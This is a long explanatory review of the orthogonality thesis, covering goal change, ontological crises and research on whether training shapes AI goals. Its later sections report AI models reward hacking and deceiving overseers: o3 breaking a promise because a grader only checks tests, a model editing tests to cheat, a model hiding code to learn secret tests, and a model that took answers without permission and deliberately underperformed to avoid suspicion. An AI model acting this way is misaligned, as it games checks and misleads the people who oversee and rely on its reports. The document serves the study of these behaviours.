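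By the same comparison, the machine should sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code and wants it to care about ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Assuming 100 paperclips to a box, the machine could hope to make at most a million by keeping its goal. Even if it thought the offer had only a one in ten billion chance of being genuine, the expected number from accepting would be 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁰, or ten million. The machine would therefore stop caring about paperclips, because it would expect more of them to exist if it did.

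### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Bostrom mentions several less dramatic exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its agreements as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so, because they may refuse to make deals with an agent they can't trust. Other agents may also have preferences about its goals, and it could change its goals to please or frustrate them. Some goals are about an agent's own goals, such as wanting to become someone motivated by compassion. And storing a goal may take more resources than it is worth. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof either way, it could save memory by deleting the half of its goal that no longer applies.

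In Bostrom's most familiar example, someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, knowing that she will come to value the child for its own sake. She may already want to be a person who cares about someone in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent and accept the new goal as part of it. Bostrom also thinks people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are, but this reason doesn't apply to the paperclip machine.

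Miller and colleagues develop the point about trust. Suppose Alice can do the machine a favour worth 100 boxes of paperclips, and the machine promises her a reward that will reduce its total by 30. After she has done the favour, the machine will have 100 boxes if it breaks its promise and 70 if it keeps it, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and does nothing, which leaves the machine with no boxes. Now suppose the machine first alters its utility function, in a way that Alice can see, so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50 boxes. Breaking the promise now scores 100 − 50 = 50, and keeping it scores 70. Alice can therefore trust the machine, and it ends up with 70 boxes, so the change was worth making by the standard of its old goal.

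Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually change its goals only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and those others can see at least part of its utility function. A reputation for honesty might serve the same purpose. But an agent that can rewrite its goals has less to fear from losing its reputation, because it can cheat someone and then change its goals to win back everyone's trust.

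An agent that can't lie is also at a disadvantage. Suppose it is defending a castle that may be strong or weak. If the castle is strong, the agent will say so. An enemy who knows this can infer from the agent's silence that the castle is weak, and attack. Miller and colleagues also describe how a paperclip maximiser could trick future enemies by visibly changing its goals so that it hated green paperclips. The enemies would then make lots of green paperclips to hurt it.

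Such changes can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites its goals to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. They then meet a third AI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks would make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes, each of which looked worthwhile at the time, and now it wants to get rid of paperclips. When it first changed its goals, it should have made sure that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original standard.

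How an agent rewrites its goals will depend on how well it understands other agents, and therefore on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues take this to refute a strong orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal in every environment. (Yudkowsky's "strong form" is a different claim.) Their argument doesn't refute the weak thesis that nearly every such combination could exist in some environment. Miller and colleagues accept that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it could keep whatever goal it had. They expect a machine to lose most of its original goal only if it has to compete with many equals to survive.

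These changes also don't depend on whether a goal is worth pursuing. The machine in the example started caring about promises because this produced more paperclips, and it would have started caring about revenge if that had produced even more.

### Petersen on working out a vague goal

Unlike the machine discussed so far, people usually don't know exactly what they want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* maintains that values in general are too complex, and too often implicit, for any utility function to capture. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is hopelessly vague. He asks whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they would snap in use. It also matters whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it, because the machine has turned all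 the paper and all the people into paperclips. If it isn't, the machine is much less dangerous.

Programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. It is hard to see how it could. If it uses some standard to judge one version of its goal better than another, then meeting that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, its choice is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen still counts this among the main philosophical problems in getting a machine to learn human values.

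In the earlier paper, he answers that the standard is coherence, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. A machine can't coherently have a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, or that requires it to use a material it knows doesn't exist. People seem to work out vague goals in a similar way. Someone who wants to be happy still has to find out what a happy life would be for her, and it isn't clear whether she is choosing means to her goal or deciding what the goal is.

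The next part of Petersen's argument is more ambitious, since he tries to get from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with the goals it will have later.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendants. Its plans must fit with their goals too.
3. The AI is itself a successor of its human designers, so its goal must also fit with theirs.
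4. The designers' goals are similarly connected with those of other people, and there is no sharp place to stop.
5. An agent that tries to make its goals cohere with everyone's is reasoning ethically, or close to it.

Petersen supports the first step with Street's example of a woman called Hortense. Like Parfit's man, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday and will want to cancel it when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks that Hortense is more like two agents at war than one agent with unusual tastes. If he is right, a mind that wants to act as one agent must respect the goals of its later selves. He thinks that by the third step the paperclip machine would realise that its designers wanted paperclips for holding paper together, and would make only useful ones.

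But the third step reverses the direction of the first two. The machine has a practical reason to care about its successors' goals, because they will decide how many paperclips there are after it is gone. Its designers' goals matter to it in this way only if the designers can still interfere. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the family shop, and see herself as continuing the family in other ways, and still coherently choose to become a dentist. The machine might want to know what its designers meant by "paperclip", but it needs a reason to prefer their meaning to one that allows more paperclips. Coherence doesn't give it one, since a precise goal of making useless paperclips is coherent.

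Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument needs many claims to be true together. Six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. He also allows an exception. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, the machine might have nothing left to work out, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

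### What if the goal refers to something that doesn't exist?

Even an exact specification of a goal depends on a theory of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls such a theory an ontology and asks what happens when an agent replaces it with a better one. Suppose a machine that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what it should try to bring about.

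AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns its own rewards, which it will still receive however its beliefs about the world change. But people who build machines usually want them to change something outside themselves. De Blanc therefore tries to translate the goal by matching each state in the new theory with one or more states in the old theory. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by how well they match.

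In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the matching between the four-cell and five-cell maps that would let each map predict the other's predictions as accurately as possible. The table shows the best result from ten runs, with values for the agent's actual goal and for another goal it might have had.

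| Cell in the new map | Matching cell in the old map | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about ½ |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's actual goal carries over unchanged, so it should go to the new right-hand end. But an agent that had wanted to stand in the second cell, and was indifferent between the others, would now half want to stand in the third. Neither map gives it any more information about what it "really" wanted.

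De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for certain simple models and would take too much computing for large ones. Other cases are harder than the corridor because nothing in the new theory corresponds to the old goal. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. Goal-content integrity gives the AI a reason to translate its goal faithfully if it can, but it doesn't determine which translation is faithful, or what the AI should do if none is.

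### Do better concepts simplify goals?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has explored the idea that learning might push an agent's goals towards simplicity. Intelligent minds find shorter ways to represent the world. For example, someone who recognises a cat in a photograph no longer has to remember every dot. If a mind represents its goals with the same concepts as its beliefs, the pressure to simplify might affect both. Ngo compares this with a person who begins by valuing honesty, dignity and kindness, and ends up treating them all as rough guides to producing as much pleasure as possible. The simplest goals might be to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern, since each copy would count separately towards the goal. Paperclip-like goals would then be a natural result of increasing intelligence. Ngo does not commit himself to this argument.

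The answer depends on whether simplifying the way a mind represents a goal also changes the goal. A cook who copies out a recipe in shorthand will still make the same cake. But the person in Ngo's comparison stops caring about honesty when a lie would produce more pleasure, so her goals have changed. An agent that protects its goals would have a reason to allow simplifications that preserve them and avoid those that change them. Ngo doubts that minds keep their goals so separate from their other concepts, and people do often seem to mix the two.

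*A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests nearly the opposite, that the same goal needs a longer description as a mind learns more. A simple AI in a maze might identify the cheese it wants by its shape and colour. A cleverer one knows that the cheese is a digital object in a computer program, and that the world contains many other things. It takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one thing from eight, but about twenty to pick out one from a million. Both suggestions could be true of different goals, and neither implies that a brilliant mind couldn't have a particular goal.

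### Are beliefs and values separate?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor thinks that goals depend partly on intelligence, because we can't neatly divide a mind into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. She rejects both the idea that goals are independent of intelligence and the opposite extreme, that all minds approach a single goal as they become more intelligent. On Bostrom's graph, the first idea corresponds to axes at right angles and the second to a diagonal line, so she calls her position between them oblique.

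We can divide the factory program in this way, but a mind with far more plans to consider has to rely on rough judgements. Thinking further may change what it seems to value as well as what it believes. Suppose a man thinks his survival depends on keeping the same atoms. He learns that physics doesn't distinguish one carbon atom from another, and he stops caring which ones he has. It is hard to say whether he has corrected a belief or changed a value.

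His behaviour may not help us decide. Suppose a machine will pay up to 10 boxes of paperclips for a guard. It may think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing something it values at 100 boxes, or a 20 per cent chance of losing something it values at 50. Either way, the expected loss is 10 boxes. Looking inside the machine would tell us which is true only if it stored its predictions separately from its values, which brains and neural networks may not do.

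Taylor also gives simpler examples. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs. These examples are convincing, but they show only that some goals require a certain level of intelligence, not that a more intelligent mind would lose its simpler goals. Bostrom allowed for such requirements when he said that a simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal.

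Changes of theory support Taylor's view better. She thinks that translating a goal from one theory to another usually involves some "warping", like matching a plan of a house to the actual rooms when there are more of them, connected differently. She doubts that there is a neutral way to decide which translation warps a goal least, and suspects that choosing a measure of warping is partly a matter of preference. If so, an agent that went through many such changes could try hard to keep its goal and still end up with a rather different one.

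One commenter on Taylor's essay replies that a superintelligence could have any coherent goal that fits an accurate theory of the world. Taylor largely accepts this, since she thinks something like a paperclip maximiser is possible. So her arguments count against Yudkowsky's claim that a strange goal adds no extra difficulty, and against the idea that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated, but not against Bostrom's claim. She suspects the truth is "probably nearly Diagonal", though she admits it is unclear what "nearly" means.

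### Where might goals settle?

Häggström, crediting a comment from Armstrong, pictures these possibilities as paths through a space in which each point is a possible final goal. An agent's goal may move through this space as the agent learns and reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, most points are places where a path could end, and an agent that starts out wanting paperclips may want them for ever. If every superintelligence would discover the true morality and obey it, all paths end at the same point. Perhaps the paths never end, in which case we could infer little from the goal designers gave a machine about what it would eventually want.

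There could also be a few stable goals, with an agent's initial goal determining which one it ends up with. Designers could not then give a superintelligence any lasting goal they liked, because two machines that started with quite different goals might end up with the same one. Häggström thinks the designers' main task would be to work out which stable goals are better than others, and to start the machine with a goal that would lead to one of those.

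## Does learning to be intelligent favour certain goals?

Designers usually have to train a machine to give it a particular goal, and training may produce some goals much more readily than others. Suppose a thousand laboratories each train a brilliant planner in whatever way they find cheapest, and 990 of the planners care about people while ten want only paperclips. The ten show that a brilliant planner can want only paperclips, but anyone about to meet a new planner from one of these laboratories should expect it to care about people. Bostrom and Armstrong would still be right about which minds are possible, but intelligence and goals would be correlated.

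Several writers think that becoming intelligent does favour certain goals, but they disagree about which ones.

### Do moral learning and general learning share a root?

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, expects intelligent machines to become responsive to ethics if they learn somewhat as children do. Babies get little explicit instruction in language or morality. They watch and listen, predict what will happen next, and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. To predict people well, a child has to keep track of what they want and believe, even when she wants and believes something else. By nine months infants can tell what someone is trying to do, and by age three or four children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

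Railton compares this with how animals find food. An animal that knows only which way to turn from one starting place will get lost if it starts from another, so animals also build mental maps that aren't centred on themselves. He thinks children map social life in the same way. They learn to see a situation from no particular person's position, which is also a large part of judging it morally.

He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between ethics and intelligence, so that a machine would lose much of its general ability if it lost its responsiveness to ethics. If he is right, engineers couldn't treat ethics as a separate component, to be added to a finished intelligence and later removed. As evidence for this connection, he cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad consequences, including for themselves.

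Psychopaths may have a single underlying problem that damages both their foresight and their concern for others, in which case neither depends on the other. Railton also acknowledges that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. He answers that they exploit communities other people have built, and that a group of such people would learn less than a group whose members trusted one another. For example, self-driving cars will become safe sooner if they share what they learn than if each withholds its data to gain an advantage.

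This shows that cooperation is useful, but it could be useful to a paperclip maximiser too. Railton ends by suggesting that superintelligent machines should see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". A machine that cooperated for this reason would stop once people were no longer useful to it. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2022), Railton set a higher standard, saying that morally relevant features have to guide what someone does, not just register with them, and that the motivation can't be merely instrumental.

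Dung points out that Railton's conclusion is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral. He says only that machines which learn as we do would tend to be, which would still make a dangerous superintelligence much less likely. Dung's objection is that learning about ethics gives a machine an ability and not a motive. That isn't quite fair to Railton, who is talking about a capacity to respond to ethical considerations as well as to detect them. But a con artist has to track what his victims want and believe as carefully as a friend would. We could write a machine's utility function as

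*U* = paperclips + *w* × (how far other people get what they want)

The machine needs to know what people want in order to predict their behaviour, whatever the value of *w*. Railton's argument makes it plausible that an intelligent machine would have this knowledge, but it gives much less support to the claim that *w* would be greater than 0.

### Does a planner need values to know what is relevant?

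In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that minds use their values to decide what to think about. An animal spits out a bitter berry because, in earlier generations, animals that swallowed such berries were more likely to die. Its sense of taste stands in for natural selection by rejecting the berry before it does harm. Eyes and ears likewise detect what matters to the animal and filter out most of the rest.

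Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs a filter of this kind, because there are far too many possibilities to examine. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A language model that chooses each word of a 500-word answer from 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. He concludes that a machine that judged everything by how many paperclips it would produce could never get started. Language models avoid the problem because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, absorbing the writers' values in the process. A model asked to maximise paperclip production might suggest new materials, but Heylighen thinks it would never suggest using human bodies.

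He is right that a planner needs shortcuts. But a chess program's shortcuts depend only on what counts as winning, and include no concern for anything beyond the board. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn to look for steel, energy and factories. The argument shows that a planner needs a sense of what is relevant to its goal. If that sense is harder to acquire for some goals than others, Yudkowsky's claim that a strange goal adds no difficulty is false, but a planner with a strange goal is still possible.

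Heylighen is predicting which values language models are likely to have, and the prediction applies best to models that have only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train these models further by rewarding some answers and not others, which can change what they do. Heylighen also allows that AI systems could evolve values that conflict with ours if they came to survive by copying themselves rather than by being useful to people.

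### Will intelligence itself become the goal?

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) predicts instead that a machine wouldn't keep a goal such as making paperclips while it improved itself and competed with others. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources begin as means and become ends. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that intelligence wouldn't make a machine kind. But it argues that machines that want more intelligence would win, because intelligence helps in every environment, whereas a trait such as a claw helps only in some.

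One of the author's arguments is that a goal like making paperclips takes resources to maintain, because a machine has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its theory of the world changes. Rivals that don't have to do this may overtake it. Suppose two machines start with equal resources and can double whatever they invest each year. If one invests everything and the other spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips each year, the first grows by a factor of 2 a year and the second by a factor of 1.98.

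| Years of competition | Size of the paperclip maker compared with its rival |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A small disadvantage can therefore be decisive if the competition goes on long enough. But a paperclip maximiser with any foresight would invest everything during the competition, as its rival does, and make its paperclips afterwards. Its only disadvantage would then be the effort of remembering its goal and translating it into new theories. If this slowed its growth by one part in a million each year, it would still be 99.9 per cent as large as its rival after a thousand years. The essay doesn't estimate how much effort this would take. The goal defended in the essay, more intelligence, may take no less effort, since it also needs translating when a machine's theories change.

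The author also argues from human history that a crude drive can become much more abstract in an intelligent creature. People's ancestors evolved to explore the next valley, and people now map the radiation left over from the early universe. This is good evidence that human goals broaden, but the author admits that people still like sweet food, so not every drive changes this way. Humans also began with many drives, which may be easier to broaden than a single precise goal.

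One reader of the essay points out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Copying software takes almost no resources, so swarms of simple programs that change quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us to control the future and would lose if they were. The author also takes very seriously the possibility that a machine with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, might defeat all its rivals before selection had time to act. The author answers that staying in control would require constant thought. It probably would, but the machine could do that thinking in order to make more paperclips.

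A defender of the orthogonality thesis can also reply that it concerns which minds could exist, not which would win a competition. Breeders can easily produce pugs, for example, even though pugs would do badly in a forest. The essay accepts this reply as a defence of the claim that minds with strange goals are possible. The selection argument still counts against the claim that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated. If translation is a real burden, the argument also counts against the claim that strange goals require no extra work.

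Even as a prediction, the essay's claim depends on who or what selects AI systems. At present companies do, and they mostly keep the ones their customers like. Heylighen thinks this makes AI systems submissive and inclined to flatter people, which is nearly the opposite of what the essay expects.

### Can training produce skill at anything?

Dung thinks that the way researchers train AI systems gives the orthogonality thesis some support. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. He observes that this works with almost any rule for giving out rewards, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Developers can train a large and sophisticated model to do nothing but raise its score in a video game. Some systems have become extremely good at exploiting a flaw in a game that let them collect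 points by going round in circles for ever. If a system's reward sets its goal, engineers can produce a highly skilled system with a pointless goal just by choosing the reward.

But a system's reward doesn't always set its goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right instead, which earned the reward as long as the coin was on the right. Dung uses "goal" in an undemanding sense, to mean a pattern in what a system does. In that sense, running to the right was the program's goal. The case shows that engineers can't choose a goal just by choosing a reward, but it doesn't show that skill favours any particular goal.

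Dung himself doubts whether the argument extends to general ability. Suppose engineers reward a machine only for counting sand. It will probably become good at counting sand, but it may never learn to negotiate, because nothing in its training required it to. To make it good at everything, they would have to train it on many kinds of task and reward it for much besides counting sand. It might then end up pursuing something that all these tasks had in common, in which case general ability would limit which goals training could produce.

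Engineers could try to avoid this by giving a machine its general abilities first and its goal later. Developers do something similar when they train a language model to predict text and then use rewards to shape its behaviour. Dung notes that it is harder to say what goals a system has if it has learned only by prediction, and that Patrick Butlin has argued that such systems have none. Experiments could help settle whether later training can give a capable model almost any goal, or whether the model's earlier learning gets in the way.

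### Do larger models have more similar preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in language models of different sizes. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, showed the models two at a time, and asked which they would prefer. Since a model may answer differently when it gets the same question again, they represented each outcome *x* by an average utility *μₓ* and a variance *σₓ*², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. On this account,

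probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the average utilities are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models made more consistent choices. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a utility function predicted their answers better. Large models also had more similar preferences to one another than small models did. If greater ability caused this similarity, it would count against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. But these models had learned from much of the same text, and the larger ones may have absorbed its values more thoroughly. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable models trained on very different text.

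The experiment also tests what models choose when asked, which may not be what they pursue. A customer made to choose between two soups will pick one even if she doesn't want soup. Similarly, a model might consistently say it prefers one outcome to another but never do anything to bring it about.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found much less agreement when he trained a small language model using its own ratings as rewards. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, without being told what to look for. The 2,400 questions were mostly about the model itself or about moral dilemmas. He repeated the training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order, and every run turned out somewhat differently. Some versions claimed to have feelings, some talked like a loyal party member, and others produced strings of hyphenated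 words or told themselves that their work deserved full marks.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model's descriptions of itself are weak evidence of its final goals. The training also wasn't designed to make the model more intelligent, so we can't learn from it where greater intelligence leads. But the project suggests that models with the same starting point can acquire quite different characters when nobody specifies what to reward.

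### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change much more than the developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, compared with none from the original model. They trained another version on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user said it was for a computer security class. That version gave hardly any harmful answers, so the first version had apparently learned from the deception as well as the code.

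Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing training as making some computations inside a model more influential and others less so. We could then explain the experiment by supposing that the same computation contributes to deceiving a programmer and to giving cruel advice, so training that strengthens it for one purpose also strengthens it for the other.

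This result concerns the model's behaviour. Most of its answers were still harmless, so the model hardly looks like an agent that had acquired cruelty as a final goal. But the result bears on whether engineers could build a capable AI with whatever goal they liked. If they tried to make a language model care only about paperclips, they might alter many of its other tendencies without meaning to. That would make some combinations of goals harder to produce by this method, but it wouldn't rule out producing them by another.

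Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps, using 51,200 answers in all. The model then behaved better in areas that the training hadn't covered, and was harder to push into playing a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training material wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

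How widely the effects spread also seems to depend on what a model learns from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved scores, but the models did no better in separate audits of their behaviour. A good score could therefore reflect either a broad change or little more than practice for the test. In neither case can we infer what Claude wants for its own sake. The results concern which behaviour training makes likely, so they don't affect the claims about possible minds.

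### Reward-seeking in one training run

If developers reward a model for honesty, it may come to value honesty or merely to do whatever earns a reward. It will behave the same way in either case as long as honesty earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to distinguish the two by changing what models believed about the "grader", the automated process that scores their work, and seeing whether they still behaved the same way.

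Researchers trained two copies of a model on different versions of a fictional world, described in thousands of generated articles, memos and other documents. In one version, the grader favours double quotation marks in computer code and users favour single ones. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If each copy tends to use the marks that its grader favours, the model is following the grader and not the users.

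Telling the model about these preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but it might not have believed the prompt, or it might have realised that it was being tested. The documents also had to describe somebody else whose preference conflicted with the grader's, because in early trials, models that learned about only one party's preference often assumed that everyone else shared it.

Højmark and colleagues measured the effect on a scale of log-odds. If a model does something with probability *p*, its log-odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and

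gap = log-odds when the grader favours it − log-odds when the grader is against it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They used this scale because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. They also checked the method on models they trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method nearly always identified the right party, though the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

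They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairings of authorities and two directions of preference. When the documents set the grader against the users, the leadership or an invented European law, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as the run went on. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap changed much less.

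In another experiment, on honesty, a supervisor made the model promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, and its last column applies the formula to these rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
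|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version wrote in its reasoning that the leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a serious failure, but that the grader would only check whether the code passed its tests. It then broke the promise. This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's confidence that a model's grasp of what is plausible will keep it ethical, since few of the people whose writing the model learned from would have approved.

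The late version also broke its promise in most cases before it had read any of the documents. This rate stayed about the same when it learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but fell to 9 per cent when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. So the late version kept its word mainly when it expected doing so to score well.

This experiment comes closer to measuring final goals than the others do, but it doesn't measure them. As Højmark and colleagues explain, one model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might want it only to stop its developers from modifying it. Their test would give the same result for both. It would also count a model as reward-seeking on coding tasks even if the model ignored graders everywhere else.

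If training for ability often produces reward-seeking, then goals and intelligence are correlated in the systems people build, and Dung's argument from the variety of possible rewards is weaker. Engineers could reward one machine for making paperclips and another for curing diseases, and both might end up with the same final goal, a high score, despite behaving very differently. A machine could still want paperclips for their own sake, but rewarding it for making them might not reliably produce that goal.

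### Does more varied training favour reward-seeking?

The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model available in versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could have either cause.

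They did find a large effect in a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it on coding tasks. In one comparison of coding style, switching the grader's preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For a second pair of models, the figures were 2 and 15. This makes it less likely that the method was picking up a quirk of o3.

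There is also a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewarded attempts at various tasks. If there are ten kinds of task, it gets 100 chances to practise a trick that works on only one kind. If there are 1,000 kinds, it gets only one chance to practise each such trick, but every attempt is still a chance to practise working out what the grader rewards. In a simple mathematical model from the essay *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at first. Each tenfold reduction in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

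Van der Weij and colleagues develop the idea in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested the framework both in theory and on real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

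But arithmetic is also useful in many environments, and so is trying to do what the developers intended, if they reward it consistently. The prediction is therefore about how widely useful a trait is, and it favours reward-seeking over honest helpfulness only when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. Like the evidence from o3, it concerns which traits are likely to spread and doesn't imply that a capable system must end up with any of them.

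### Signs of reward-seeking in newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence about more recent models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

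These are reports of behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model might cheat to get a high score or to finish the work, and another might refrain because it cares about honesty or expects to be caught.

Anthropic also examined the internal representations of one of its models, Claude Fable 5. The model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So that representation helped to cause its behaviour, although the model might still have wanted the grader's approval only as a means to something else. The finding concerns what current training tends to produce, and doesn't show what a different kind of training could produce.
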